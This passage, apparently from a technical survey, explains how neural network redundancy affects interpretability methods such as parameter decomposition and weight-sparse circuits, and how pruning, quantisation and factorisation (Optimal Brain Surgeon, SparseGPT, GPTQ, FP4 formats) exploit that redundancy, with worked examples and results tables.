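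To find out whether two networks have different features, researchers need to know how much their tool's results vary on a single network. If two autoencoders trained on the same network match on 60% of their latents, a 60% match between autoencoders trained on different networks is no evidence that the networks' features differ. A 40% match would be evidence of a difference, provided that the researchers had first aligned the two networks' activations. Without alignment, a rotation of the residual stream could lower the match without changing what either network computes.

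## Can interpretability methods be built to allow for redundancy?

Rotating a transformer's residual stream changes its activations but not its output, so a method that works with raw weights or activations partly describes an arbitrary choice of axes. Some researchers try to remove such choices from the description, or train networks that have fewer of them. Others split the weights into parts that each matter on only some inputs, or accept that several explanations will pass the tests and report all of them.

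### Coordinates without the redundant directions

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that parameters with no influence on the output obscure the ones that do the work. They describe three structures that create such freedom on the training data:

- **Linearly dependent activations.** If one neuron's output is always twice another's, a neuron in the next layer that gives them weights w₁ and w₂ depends only on w₁ + 2w₂. A next layer of 500 neurons then has 500 free directions.
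- **Linearly dependent gradients.** If some combination of neurons in the next layer has no effect on the final output, the weights that feed it are free, at least for small changes.
- **Synchronised neurons.** ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs act like a linear layer, so their weights can mix as well as rescale. A group of three has up to 3² = 9 free directions, compared with 3 from rescaling alone.

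Bushnaq and colleagues count the parameters that matter using an effective parameter count, defined as twice the learning coefficient of the difference in outputs, measured at a chosen tolerance instead of in the limit of zero. The earlier loss w₁² + 10⁻⁸w₂² has an effective count of 2 in the limit but only 1 at a tolerance of 0.01, where w₂ makes no practical difference. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem. They suggest that researchers comparing networks trained from different seeds could use the variation between the seeds.

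They also propose new axes for each layer, called the interaction basis:

1. Record the layer's activations on a dataset. Drop the directions in which they hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Compute the gradients of the final outputs with respect to these rescaled activations. Rotate the axes to match the directions that affect the outputs most, and drop any direction with no effect.
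3. Rescale each axis by the size of its effect.

Applying an invertible linear change to the activations and undoing it in the next layer's weights does not change the final axes, apart from sign flips and ties between equally important directions. Step 2 also discards the unread neuron from the previous section, relu(3x₂), because its outgoing weight is zero. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance alone, would keep that neuron because its output varies a lot.

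The derivation assumes that activations and gradients are independent and that each layer can be treated separately. These assumptions make the result fairly compact. The axes for a layer of width 768 take about 590,000 numbers, whereas one of Matveev and colleagues' eigenvectors for GPT-2 small would take 124 million.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that needs less computation because it uses gradients of the next layer's features instead of gradients of the final outputs. It worked best on five small CIFAR-10 classifiers. In every layer of all five, it needed fewer connections between features than PCA did to preserve accuracy. It also found a direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. Setting the value along this direction to its average for the correct category raised one network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%,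 which is good causal evidence for the animal-vehicle interpretation. The classifiers were weak, though, only a few percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on the pixels.

On GPT-2 small, the leading directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others was no easier to interpret than PCA's. With either set of directions, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1. They conclude that the method in its current form doesn't suit large language models. One likely reason is superposition, because the method allows at most one feature per dimension and so can't separate features that share dimensions.

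### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Like Li and colleagues' subspace training, it builds the weights from directions in parameter space, but it trains the directions instead of fixing them at random. It looks for directions that are redundant on some inputs and needed on others. The learning coefficient can't reveal these directions because it describes degeneracy over all the data at once.

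In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the weights form a matrix with 2 rows and 3 columns, one column per feature. A good decomposition would split this matrix into three parts, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. When only the first feature is active, the other two parts are multiplied by zero and can be removed. A standard factorisation would find only two parts, because the matrix has rank 2, and would mix the features.

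A second method from 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition, reduced the computation needed by building each part from rank-one matrices. These methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some in superposition and some that don't match individual neurons, heads or layers. Parameter decomposition also identified the induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial copying task.

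Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model. An auxiliary network gives each rank-one part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The method then multiplies the part by a number between g and 1, called a mask, and compares the output with the original. A part with g = 1 must stay whole, while a part with g = 0 can be anywhere from absent to whole. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

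| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes under masks chosen to do the most damage |
| Importance minimality | Too many important parts at once, measured by the sum of gᵖ for some p > 0 |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that are important on many tokens |
| Delta | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts |

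The adversarial and frequency terms are the main additions to the stochastic method. With importances of 0 or 1, a part that matters on n tokens has a frequency penalty proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 666 for one part that matters on 100 tokens, but about 567 in total for two parts that matter on 50 tokens each. The penalty therefore favours splitting a part that does two unrelated jobs, even though importance minimality is the same in both cases.

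Random and adversarial masks prevent a decomposition from passing the test as a lookup table. If the test only switched off all the unimportant parts together, a decomposition could pass by having a separate part for each training input that reproduced the right output on that input alone, which wouldn't explain anything. It fails the stricter test because parts made for other inputs interfere when they are partly switched on.

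The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, and seems to be the largest that anyone has decomposed in full. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the embedding matrices and decomposed the other 24 matrices. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Many attention parts were spread over several heads. Removing one query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, and an analysis of its interaction with one key part found the same effect across several heads. Analysing one head at a time would have split this behaviour across separate analyses.

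The reconstruction is far from exact. Keeping only the parts with importance above 0.1 raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.95, which is about 27% more perplexity and equals the loss the original model had reached after 11% of its training computation. Adversarial masks did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but argue that demanding complete robustness could rule out useful explanations, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from otherwise inactive parts.

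The decomposition is also far from unique. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, but the parts themselves changed with the random seed. The researchers matched each part's input vector to the most similar one from another run and found an average cosine similarity of 0.52. The same comparison gave 0.48 for output vectors and 0.28 for whole rank-one parts. Untrained parts scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01 respectively. Transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer's computation using sparse features, reached 0.81 when trained in the usual way on single layers, but scored no better than the decomposition when trained on the model's final output.

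Strict masking can't remove every ambiguity. Suppose either of two parts, A or B, is enough to produce the right output. Marking both as unimportant fails, because a mask can then remove both. But marking only A or only B as important passes. The same ambiguity made ACDC's circuits depend on the order in which it deleted edges.

### Training networks with less freedom

Another option is to restrict the weights during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) trains transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. This removes much of the freedom to change coordinates. If a row of a head's value matrix is (3, 0), rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into about (2.1, 2.1), which has one more nonzero weight. Reordering and rescaling don't add nonzero weights, so they remain possible.

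For several simple tasks, Gao and colleagues pruned sparse and dense models to find the smallest circuit that could do each task. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the rest of the model didn't contain an adequate backup. The circuit may still not be unique, because an alternative could share some of its essential nodes.

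*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares sparse transformers with dense ones, including Pythia-70M. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Comparing sparse and dense models with the same pretraining loss doesn't show how much sparsity reduces performance at a given size. Any sparse network is also a possible setting of the weights in a dense network of the same shape, so the best sparse network can't have a lower training loss than the best dense one. A sparse model will usually have to be larger to match a well-trained dense model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes the sparse models as keeping only "some language modeling capability".

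The approach also explains a newly trained network instead of one that people already use. Gao and colleagues try to connect the sparse model to an existing dense model with bridges, which are linear maps between the two models' activations. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. But a sparse layer could compute the right activations differently from the dense layer it replaces, so good predictions alone don't show that the two layers share a mechanism.

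### Reporting what the alternatives share

Researchers can also change what they report without changing the network or the search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, alongside the tests on other conditions described earlier.

These tests have to switch on only the edges that the search selected. If a circuit contains one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, many evaluations leave the other 49 on as well, so the circuit's score partly reflects connections it doesn't include. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

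How many runs an edge must appear in also matters. If two edges are interchangeable and each run keeps one of them at random, the chance that the same edge appears in all five runs is 1 in 16. Keeping only the edges found in every run would therefore usually discard both. With an odd number of runs, a majority rule always keeps exactly one. This may help explain why, in the largest Pythia model, the edges found in at least three conditions worked so much better than those found in all five.

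When components A and B are interchangeable, the majority circuit contains an arbitrary choice between them that looks like a stable finding. It would be better to report "either A or B". This is also shorter than listing every circuit, since six interchangeable pairs produce 2⁶ = 64 circuits but take only six lines to describe.

Repeating a search can't reveal alternatives that the search method never selects, and transfer tests can miss small differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own condition only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also didn't test whether circuits use different features within the same component.

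### Is uniqueness the right aim?

Méloux and colleagues borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine a single value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. They suggest that anyone who needs a unique explanation, for example because they want it to provide a sense of understanding, could adopt stricter criteria, even if prediction and control don't require them. They also mention a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation.

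Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations for the same behaviour of the same network at the same level of detail. Philosophers of science have long accepted that one phenomenon can have several explanations if these answer different questions or simplify in different ways, but that doesn't resolve these conflicts.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that parameter decomposition has a single correct answer. They suggest that a space of decompositions may be equally faithful to the network, and they value faithfulness more than agreement between seeds.

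Uniqueness is a poor aim on its own, because an arbitrary rule can always produce it. If edges A and B are interchangeable, a rule that prefers the earlier layer might always select A. This gives a unique explanation, but one that wrongly predicts that the network will fail without A. The explanation "either A or B" correctly predicts that removing one edge is harmless but removing both is not. Testing more interventions can therefore rule out explanations that an ordinary accuracy test would accept. If two explanations agree about every possible intervention, choosing between them is a matter of convenience, like choosing between two sets of weights related by a symmetry.

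Researchers can test only a small share of the possible interventions, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest concentrating on the ones people would realistically make when studying or editing a model. They tried one such edit on a part of their model that was active where an emoticon had begun, for example after a colon. When they changed its output vector to favour the letter "o", the model became more likely to write ":o". Their explanation of this part had correctly predicted that main effect.

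A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change as the manual edit and disturbed the model's other predictions less, but an adapter trained on only 10 examples disturbed predictions on unrelated text more than the manual edit did. Bushnaq and colleagues picked this task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to it, so the edit is a favourable case.

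## How do pruning, quantisation and factorisation exploit redundancy?

Pruning deletes weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers from a trained network. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorisation replaces a large weight matrix with the product of thinner ones. All three rely mainly on approximate redundancy. They change the network's function slightly, and the goal is to keep its outputs on ordinary data almost the same.

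### Which weight is cheapest to delete?

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. This is simple, but a small weight can matter more than a large one if the loss curves steeply in its direction. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed a better ranking. It starts from the change in loss that a change δ in the weights produces, ignoring terms beyond the second order:

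ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (the last sum is over pairs with i ≠ j)

Here g is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian. Once training has converged, the gradient is about zero, so the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues also assume that the increases in loss from separate deletions add up, which removes the last sum. Deleting weight wᵢ means δᵢ = −wᵢ, so the estimated increase in loss, called the weight's saliency, is ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². A weight of 0.5 with curvature 8 has a saliency of 1, while a weight of 1 with curvature 0.5 has a saliency of 0.25, so the larger weight should be deleted first.

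Optimal Brain Damage tested its saliency estimates on a digit recogniser with 2,578 parameters. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in loss well for about the first 800 deletions, then underestimated it. Retraining after deletions made it possible to remove about 1,500 parameters with almost no change in training or test loss.

### Letting the other weights compensate

Adding up the saliencies of individual weights ignores the case where two weights have nearly the same effect. Suppose a linear neuron has weights w = (1, 1) and two strongly correlated inputs, so that H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. Each weight has a saliency of 0.5, which suggests that deleting both would raise the loss by 1. The true increase is 1.9, because the errors reinforce each other. Deleting just one weight can raise the loss by much less than 0.5 if the other is adjusted to compensate.

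Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, derived the best adjustment and called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon. To delete weight w_q, they minimise ½δᵀHδ over all changes δ with δ_q = −w_q. A Lagrange multiplier μ for this constraint gives Hδ = −μe_q, where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The change δ is therefore proportional to column q of H⁻¹, and the constraint fixes its size:

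δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

cost = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

In the example, H⁻¹ has 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26 on its diagonal and −0.9/0.19 ≈ −4.74 elsewhere. Deleting the first weight gives δ = (−1, 0.9), so the second weight rises to 1.9 and the loss increases by 1/(2 × 5.26) = 0.095. If the two inputs were always identical, the second weight would rise to 2 and the loss would not change, as with the duplicate neurons described earlier.

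Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian of every problem they studied. They compared three methods by pruning one weight from a nine-weight XOR network. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not then recover XOR. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose the correct weight to delete for every starting point they tried. On three small logic benchmarks, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 respectively without reducing accuracy.

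Even this method can only remove individual weights. In the two-weight example, the Hessian's eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the trained weights lie entirely along the first. Removing the second direction leaves the loss unchanged, while deleting either weight raises it by at least 0.095. Matveev and colleagues found a similar advantage in their teacher-student networks, where ranking eigenvectors by a saliency of this kind instead of by curvature alone cut the number of directions needed to rebuild a network by about half.

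### Pruning models with billions of weights

A full Hessian for a 175-billion-parameter model would have more than 10²² entries. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoids it by treating each layer separately. For a layer with weights W and inputs X, the method seeks a sparse matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared change in the layer's output. This error is quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas are exact for it.

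All the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, so each row of W starts with the same Hessian, XXᵀ. But once the rows have lost different weights, each row needs its own matrix inverse, which is far too slow. SparseGPT gets around this by restricting which weights can compensate:

1. Run 128 passages of ordinary web text through the model and compute XXᵀ for the layer.
2. Take the columns of W from left to right in blocks of 128. In each block, mark the weights that are cheapest to delete.
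3. Delete the marked weights one column at a time. After each deletion, adjust only the weights further to the right in the same row.
4. Continue with the next block, and then with the next layer.

Every row now uses the same sequence of inverses, so the algorithm computes them only once. This restriction can increase the error. In the two-weight example, deleting the left weight still gives an error of 0.095, but deleting the right one gives 0.5 because no weight remains to compensate. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the layer errors were on average only about 20% larger than with full compensation. *ROSE* (2026) tries to reduce the error further by changing the order of the columns.

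The table gives the WikiText perplexity of OPT, a family of public language models, after half the weights in each linear layer have been removed. Neither method retrains the models.

| Model | Original | Magnitude pruning | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 |
| OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 |
| OPT-66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 |
| OPT-175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 |

The largest model seems to improve, but its perplexity rises slightly on two other text collections, from 12.01 to 12.37 and from 10.13 to 10.36. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that larger models are easier to prune because they are more overparameterised.

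Magnitude pruning fails so badly in large language models partly because of outlier features, a few coordinates of the internal state that are about 100 times larger than typical ones. A weight of 0.05 that multiplies an input of 100 contributes 5, while a weight of 2 that multiplies an input of 1 contributes only 2. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), Sun, Liu and colleagues therefore score each weight by its size times the norm of its input, |Wᵢⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖. Their method, Wanda, deletes the lowest-scoring weights of each neuron and leaves the others unchanged. The score ranks a neuron's weights exactly as Optimal Brain Damage would if the loss were the error in the layer's output.

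The next table gives average accuracy on seven tasks for two LLaMA models. In the 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero.

| Model | Pattern | Original | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 50%, any position | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 2:4 | 60.0% | 44.7% | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50%, any position | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
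| LLaMA-65B | 2:4 | 67.0% | 61.3% | 62.6% | 62.8% |

Most of the gain over magnitude pruning comes from choosing the right weights to remove. Adjusting the remaining weights gives SparseGPT a clear advantage only in the smaller model with the 2:4 pattern, where the choice of weights is most restricted.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin asked in 2018 whether the surviving weights could have learned the task alone. According to their lottery ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained by itself for at most the same number of steps. They searched for such "winning tickets" as follows:

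1. Save the random starting weights and train the whole network.
2. Delete the smallest trained weights, for example a fifth of them.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values and train again.
4. Repeat. After ten rounds of deleting a fifth, 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the weights remain.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" (Frankle and Carbin, 2019) reported that small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain "winning tickets", which are subnetworks that can be trained on their own to match the full network's accuracy. These had less than 10–20% of the original weights. The same subnetworks did much worse when training started from new random values, so the original starting values mattered as well as the connections.

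The lottery ticket procedure failed on larger networks, such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet, until Frankle and others reset the surviving weights to their values from slightly later in training. This weakens the original claim, because the successful subnetwork then depends on a short period of training with all the weights present. Frankle and others later linked success to linear mode connectivity. Subnetworks matched the full network when two copies, trained from the reset point on differently ordered data, ended with weights that could be joined by a straight line along which the loss did not rise.

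Finding a ticket also requires training the full network first, so the procedure doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. It was mainly useful as evidence that a network can need far fewer weights than it starts with, provided those weights have the right initial values.

### Neurons, heads and layers

Removing whole neurons, heads or layers leaves smaller matrices that ordinary hardware can multiply quickly, but it gives less choice about which weights to remove. Deleting one attention head from GPT-2 small removes 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, including any that matter. Frantar and Alistarh point out that ResNet-50 can easily lose 90% of its individual weights, but removing more than half of its columns without losing accuracy is difficult even with extensive retraining.

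Layers are convenient to remove because each one adds its output to the residual stream, so the next layer still receives an input of the right shape if one is missing. Removing layers is an old idea. Le Cun and colleagues removed the second-to-last layer of a 10,000-parameter digit-recognition network, halving its parameters. The training loss rose tenfold, but the network made slightly fewer classification errors on test images.

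*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier studies removed 20–25% of the layers from language models and kept over 80% of the original accuracy on classification benchmarks. This is a modest standard, since a model that scored 70% on four-choice questions could fall to about 56% and still meet it. Performance fell more on tasks that require the model to write out its reasoning, and further training recovered only part of the loss.

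Many methods look for redundant layers by measuring the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. If the residual stream has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the similarity is 0.995, so the layer appears redundant even though the vector it adds may determine which token the model outputs. *SimDiff* (2026) combines similarity with two measures of how strongly a layer transforms its input. At a 25% pruning ratio, it kept over 91% of LLaMA2-7B's performance.

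Deeper layers often look the most redundant. They may have little left to do, or training may have failed to make good use of them. In many transformers, the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so an addition of the same size changes the stream less in later layers. This could weaken what those layers learn. The model should tolerate losing the layers under either explanation, so removing them can't show which is right. If the layers are undertrained, better training might make them useful and leave less for compression to remove.

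In some models, the last layers are more sensitive to pruning than earlier ones. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned two-thirds of the layers of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B to the 2:4 pattern, accuracy was highest if they left the last third unpruned.

Which layers are removed also depends on how researchers measure the damage. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) found that a perplexity criterion mostly removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while a criterion based on task answers removed more scattered ones. The choice of criterion mattered far more than the search algorithm. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) found that the pattern of redundancy also varies with the architecture, so its method groups similar layers before setting how many to remove from each group.

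Engineers often follow structural pruning with distillation, in which the smaller model learns to reproduce the original model's output probabilities. If the original gives "sofa" a probability of 60% and "couch" 35%, the smaller model learns from both probabilities, whereas ordinary training shows it only the word that came next in the text. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) uses pruning and distillation to compress a Polish language model.

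### Rounding weights

Quantisation keeps every weight but restricts it to a small set of values, at most 16 with 4 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value ignores correlations between inputs, as Optimal Brain Damage does. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) instead applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon correction to the rounding error.

For the same two correlated inputs, suppose the weights are (0.4, 0.4) and must be rounded to whole numbers. Plain rounding gives (0, 0), with a loss of 0.304. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and adds 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the second, which becomes 0.76 and rounds to 1. The result, (0, 1), has a loss of only 0.044, even though the second weight ends up 0.6 from its original value, compared with 0.4 under plain rounding.

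SparseGPT's left-to-right procedure comes from GPTQ. An older method had rounded the easiest weight in each row first. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works almost as well in large layers, and it lets all the rows share their matrix inverses. They correct 128 columns at a time before updating the rest of the matrix, because with constant updates most of the time would go to moving data. They also calculate the required parts of the inverses in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, a stable way to factorise a matrix, because numerical errors otherwise build up and ruin some layers of large models.

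Quantising OPT-175B to 4 bits with GPTQ raised its WikiText perplexity from 8.34 to 8.37, while plain rounding raised it to 10.54. At 3 bits, GPTQ reached 8.68 and plain rounding about 7,300. With a separate scale for each group of 32 weights, 2-bit values gave a perplexity of 8.94 and took about 2.6 bits per weight in total.

Larger models were usually easier to quantise, but OPT-66B was an exception. At 3 bits, its perplexity was 14.16, worse than OPT-30B's 10.27. Frantar and colleagues noticed that many neurons in OPT-66B's early layers were dead (they never fired) and suggested that this may make the model harder to compress. A network can therefore contain completely redundant neurons while the rest of it tolerates rounding poorly.

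*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) shows that GPTQ is equivalent to Babai's nearest plane algorithm, a 1986 method for finding a nearby point in a lattice (a regular grid that may be skewed). For GPTQ, each lattice point is the layer output from one choice of rounded weights. *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (2025) gives a second, shorter proof.

### Rotating outliers away

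Storing the weights in 4 bits saves memory, but faster 4-bit arithmetic requires 4-bit activations too. Outlier features make this difficult. The usual 4-bit floating-point format, FP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so each block of numbers shares a scale that multiplies all its values. If the largest activation in a block is 24, the scale must be 4 to represent it, and any activation below 1 in size rounds to 0.

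Rotation can spread an outlier over several coordinates. A 4×4 Hadamard matrix with entries of ½ and −½ turns the block (9, 1, 1, 1) into (6, 4, 4, 4), which FP4 represents exactly with a scale of 1. Without the rotation, a scale of 1.5 would keep the 9 but round each 1 to 0.75. This example is unusually neat, and real blocks still have rounding errors after rotation.

The rotation doesn't change the layer's output before rounding. If R is the Hadamard matrix, replacing the inputs X with XR and the weights W with WR gives

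(XR)(WR)ᵀ = XRRᵀWᵀ = XWᵀ

Rotating the residual stream uses the symmetry described earlier. Engineers can merge the rotation into the weights, so it adds no time when the model runs. Inside a layer, an activation function can prevent this merging, in which case the program has to rotate those activations while the model runs.

A symmetry can help with compression even though it accounts for few parameters. All the rotated copies of a network compute the same function, but some lose much less accuracy than others when rounded.

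### Four-bit formats

Current chips support two main versions of FP4. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 numbers a scale that must be a power of two, while NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with a more precise 8-bit scale. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5. NVFP4 also has one scale for the whole tensor (the array of weights or activations).

*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov et al., 2025) tested the MXFP4 and NVFP4 formats on Llama-3 and Qwen3 models, with weights and activations in 4 bits. MXFP4 lost about 10% of the original accuracy. A version of GPTQ with rotations inside small blocks brought MXFP4 within 1–2% of NVFP4, and large models kept up to 98–99% of their 16-bit accuracy in either format.

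With plain rounding, rotation helped MXFP4 but hurt NVFP4. NVFP4's scale is precise enough to represent the largest number in each block well, and an outlier can affect only the 15 other numbers in its block. Rotation spreads the rounding error evenly, so the largest number is represented less accurately. In larger blocks, an outlier makes more of the other numbers round to zero, so spreading it out helps.

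Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, found a similar difference in six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits, rotating small blocks worked better than rotating the full width. They also found a better way to choose the scale for MXFP4 weights. The standard rule can scale a block's largest number to anything from 4 up to 8, but the largest FP4 value is 6, so 7.8 becomes 6. Their rule doubles the scale when the largest scaled value is 7 or more, so 7.8 becomes 3.9, which rounds to 4 and represents 8 at the original scale. This improved on the standard rule in 67% of the 4-bit configurations they tested. Combined with block rotation and error correction, it raised accuracy by about 3% over their baseline.

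Keeping the activations at higher precision recovered most of the remaining loss. With 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, Llama-3.1-8B matched or exceeded its 16-bit baseline.

Small vision models lose more accuracy when quantised. In *Characterizing the Impact of NVFP4 Quantization for Low-Power Edge AI Deployment* (2026), using FP4 activations without scales destroyed the accuracy of most networks. After retraining, NVFP4, which includes scales, beat unscaled FP4 by 29.0 percentage points on MobileNetV3 and 46.8 points on MobileNetV4, two image classifiers for phones.

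Engineers can also train language models in NVFP4 from the start. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports consistently better training than with MXFP4. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes two precautions that help keep it stable:

- Weights share a scale in 16 × 16 squares. Training uses each matrix once as it is and once transposed, and blocks along a single row could round the same weight differently each time.
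- Gradients use stochastic rounding. A gradient of 0.1 becomes 0.5 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.1. Ordinary rounding would always turn it into 0, and the weight would never receive the update.

### Replacing a matrix with thinner ones

Factorisation exploits directions that a whole matrix can do without. The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as

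W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each term has rank one and the strengths σ decrease. Keeping the first r terms gives the closest matrix of rank r. The squared error is the sum of the dropped σ².

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while its two rank-r factors have 8,192r between them. Factorisation therefore saves space only when r is below 2,048, and halving the size requires r = 1,024, a quarter of the original rank. It works well only if the rank-one terms it drops are weak. Trained weight matrices often have many moderately strong terms, because they start as random matrices of full rank and training needn't remove any of these terms.

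Activations often depend on fewer directions, because the inputs a network receives are highly correlated. Yu and Wu reported in 2023 that transformers' activations were close to low rank while their weights weren't. In the two-weight example, 95% of the inputs' total variance lies along (1, 1), whatever the weights are. If the columns of P are the k main directions of a layer's inputs, replacing W with the product of two thin matrices, WP and Pᵀ, preserves the output for the part of the input in those directions.

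A low-rank factorisation of a weight matrix W should minimise the error in the layer's output, as SparseGPT does for pruning and GPTQ does for quantisation, rather than the error in W. Suppose W has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its two independent inputs have root-mean-square sizes of 10 and 0.1. The rank-one matrix closest to W keeps the entry 2 and loses the output from the first input, which gives a mean squared error of 100. Keeping the entry 1 instead gives an error of only 0.04. The result depends on the data used to choose which directions to keep, because other inputs may vary along the directions that were dropped.

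### Which savings make a network faster?

A zero weight saves no time in an ordinary matrix multiplication, because the hardware still multiplies by it. It saves memory only if the file omits it and records its position. If one extra bit per position marks whether the weight is zero, a matrix with half its weights zero and the rest stored in 4 bits takes 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 bits per position. Frantar and Alistarh found that this sparse version of OPT-175B had lower perplexity than ordinary 3-bit GPTQ, 8.29 against 8.68.

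The table gives measured speeds relative to the uncompressed version. The second row is for single matrix multiplications, and the other rows are for whole models.

| Saving | Test | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights zero, any position | OPT-2.7B on a CPU | 1.82× | Frantar and Alistarh |
| 2:4 pattern | Layers of OPT-175B on a GPU | 1.54–1.79× | Frantar and Alistarh |
| 12 layers removed | Llama-3.1-8B | up to 1.49× | *SimDiff* |
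| 3-bit weights | OPT-175B on A100 GPUs, one token at a time | 3.25× | Frantar and colleagues |
| 4-bit weights and activations | B200 and RTX 5090 GPUs | up to 2.2× and 4× | Egiazarian and colleagues |

Scattered zeros need special software to speed up a network, and this software came close to the ideal twofold speedup on the CPU. GPUs from NVIDIA's Ampere generation onwards can skip zeros in the 2:4 pattern, but this pattern reduces accuracy more than scattered zeros do. Removing layers needs no special support. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so removing 12 could make it at most 1.6 times as fast.

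The 3-bit speedup comes entirely from moving less data. The GPU converts each weight back to 16 bits before multiplying, so it does no less arithmetic. The smaller model also fits on one GPU instead of five. When a model writes one token at a time for one user, loading the weights takes most of the time, so 3-bit storage helps a lot. It helps less when the model processes many requests together, because each loaded weight is used for many tokens and arithmetic takes up more of the time. Chips that multiply 4-bit numbers directly can speed up the arithmetic as well, but only if the activations can also be rounded to 4 bits without losing much accuracy.

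## What limits compression, and what is lost on the way?

GPTQ can round the weights of OPT-175B to 4 bits with almost no rise in perplexity, but any algorithm that keeps shrinking a network will eventually lose some of what the network has learned. One way to look for the limit is to estimate how many bits it takes to describe what was learned.

### The shortest description of a network

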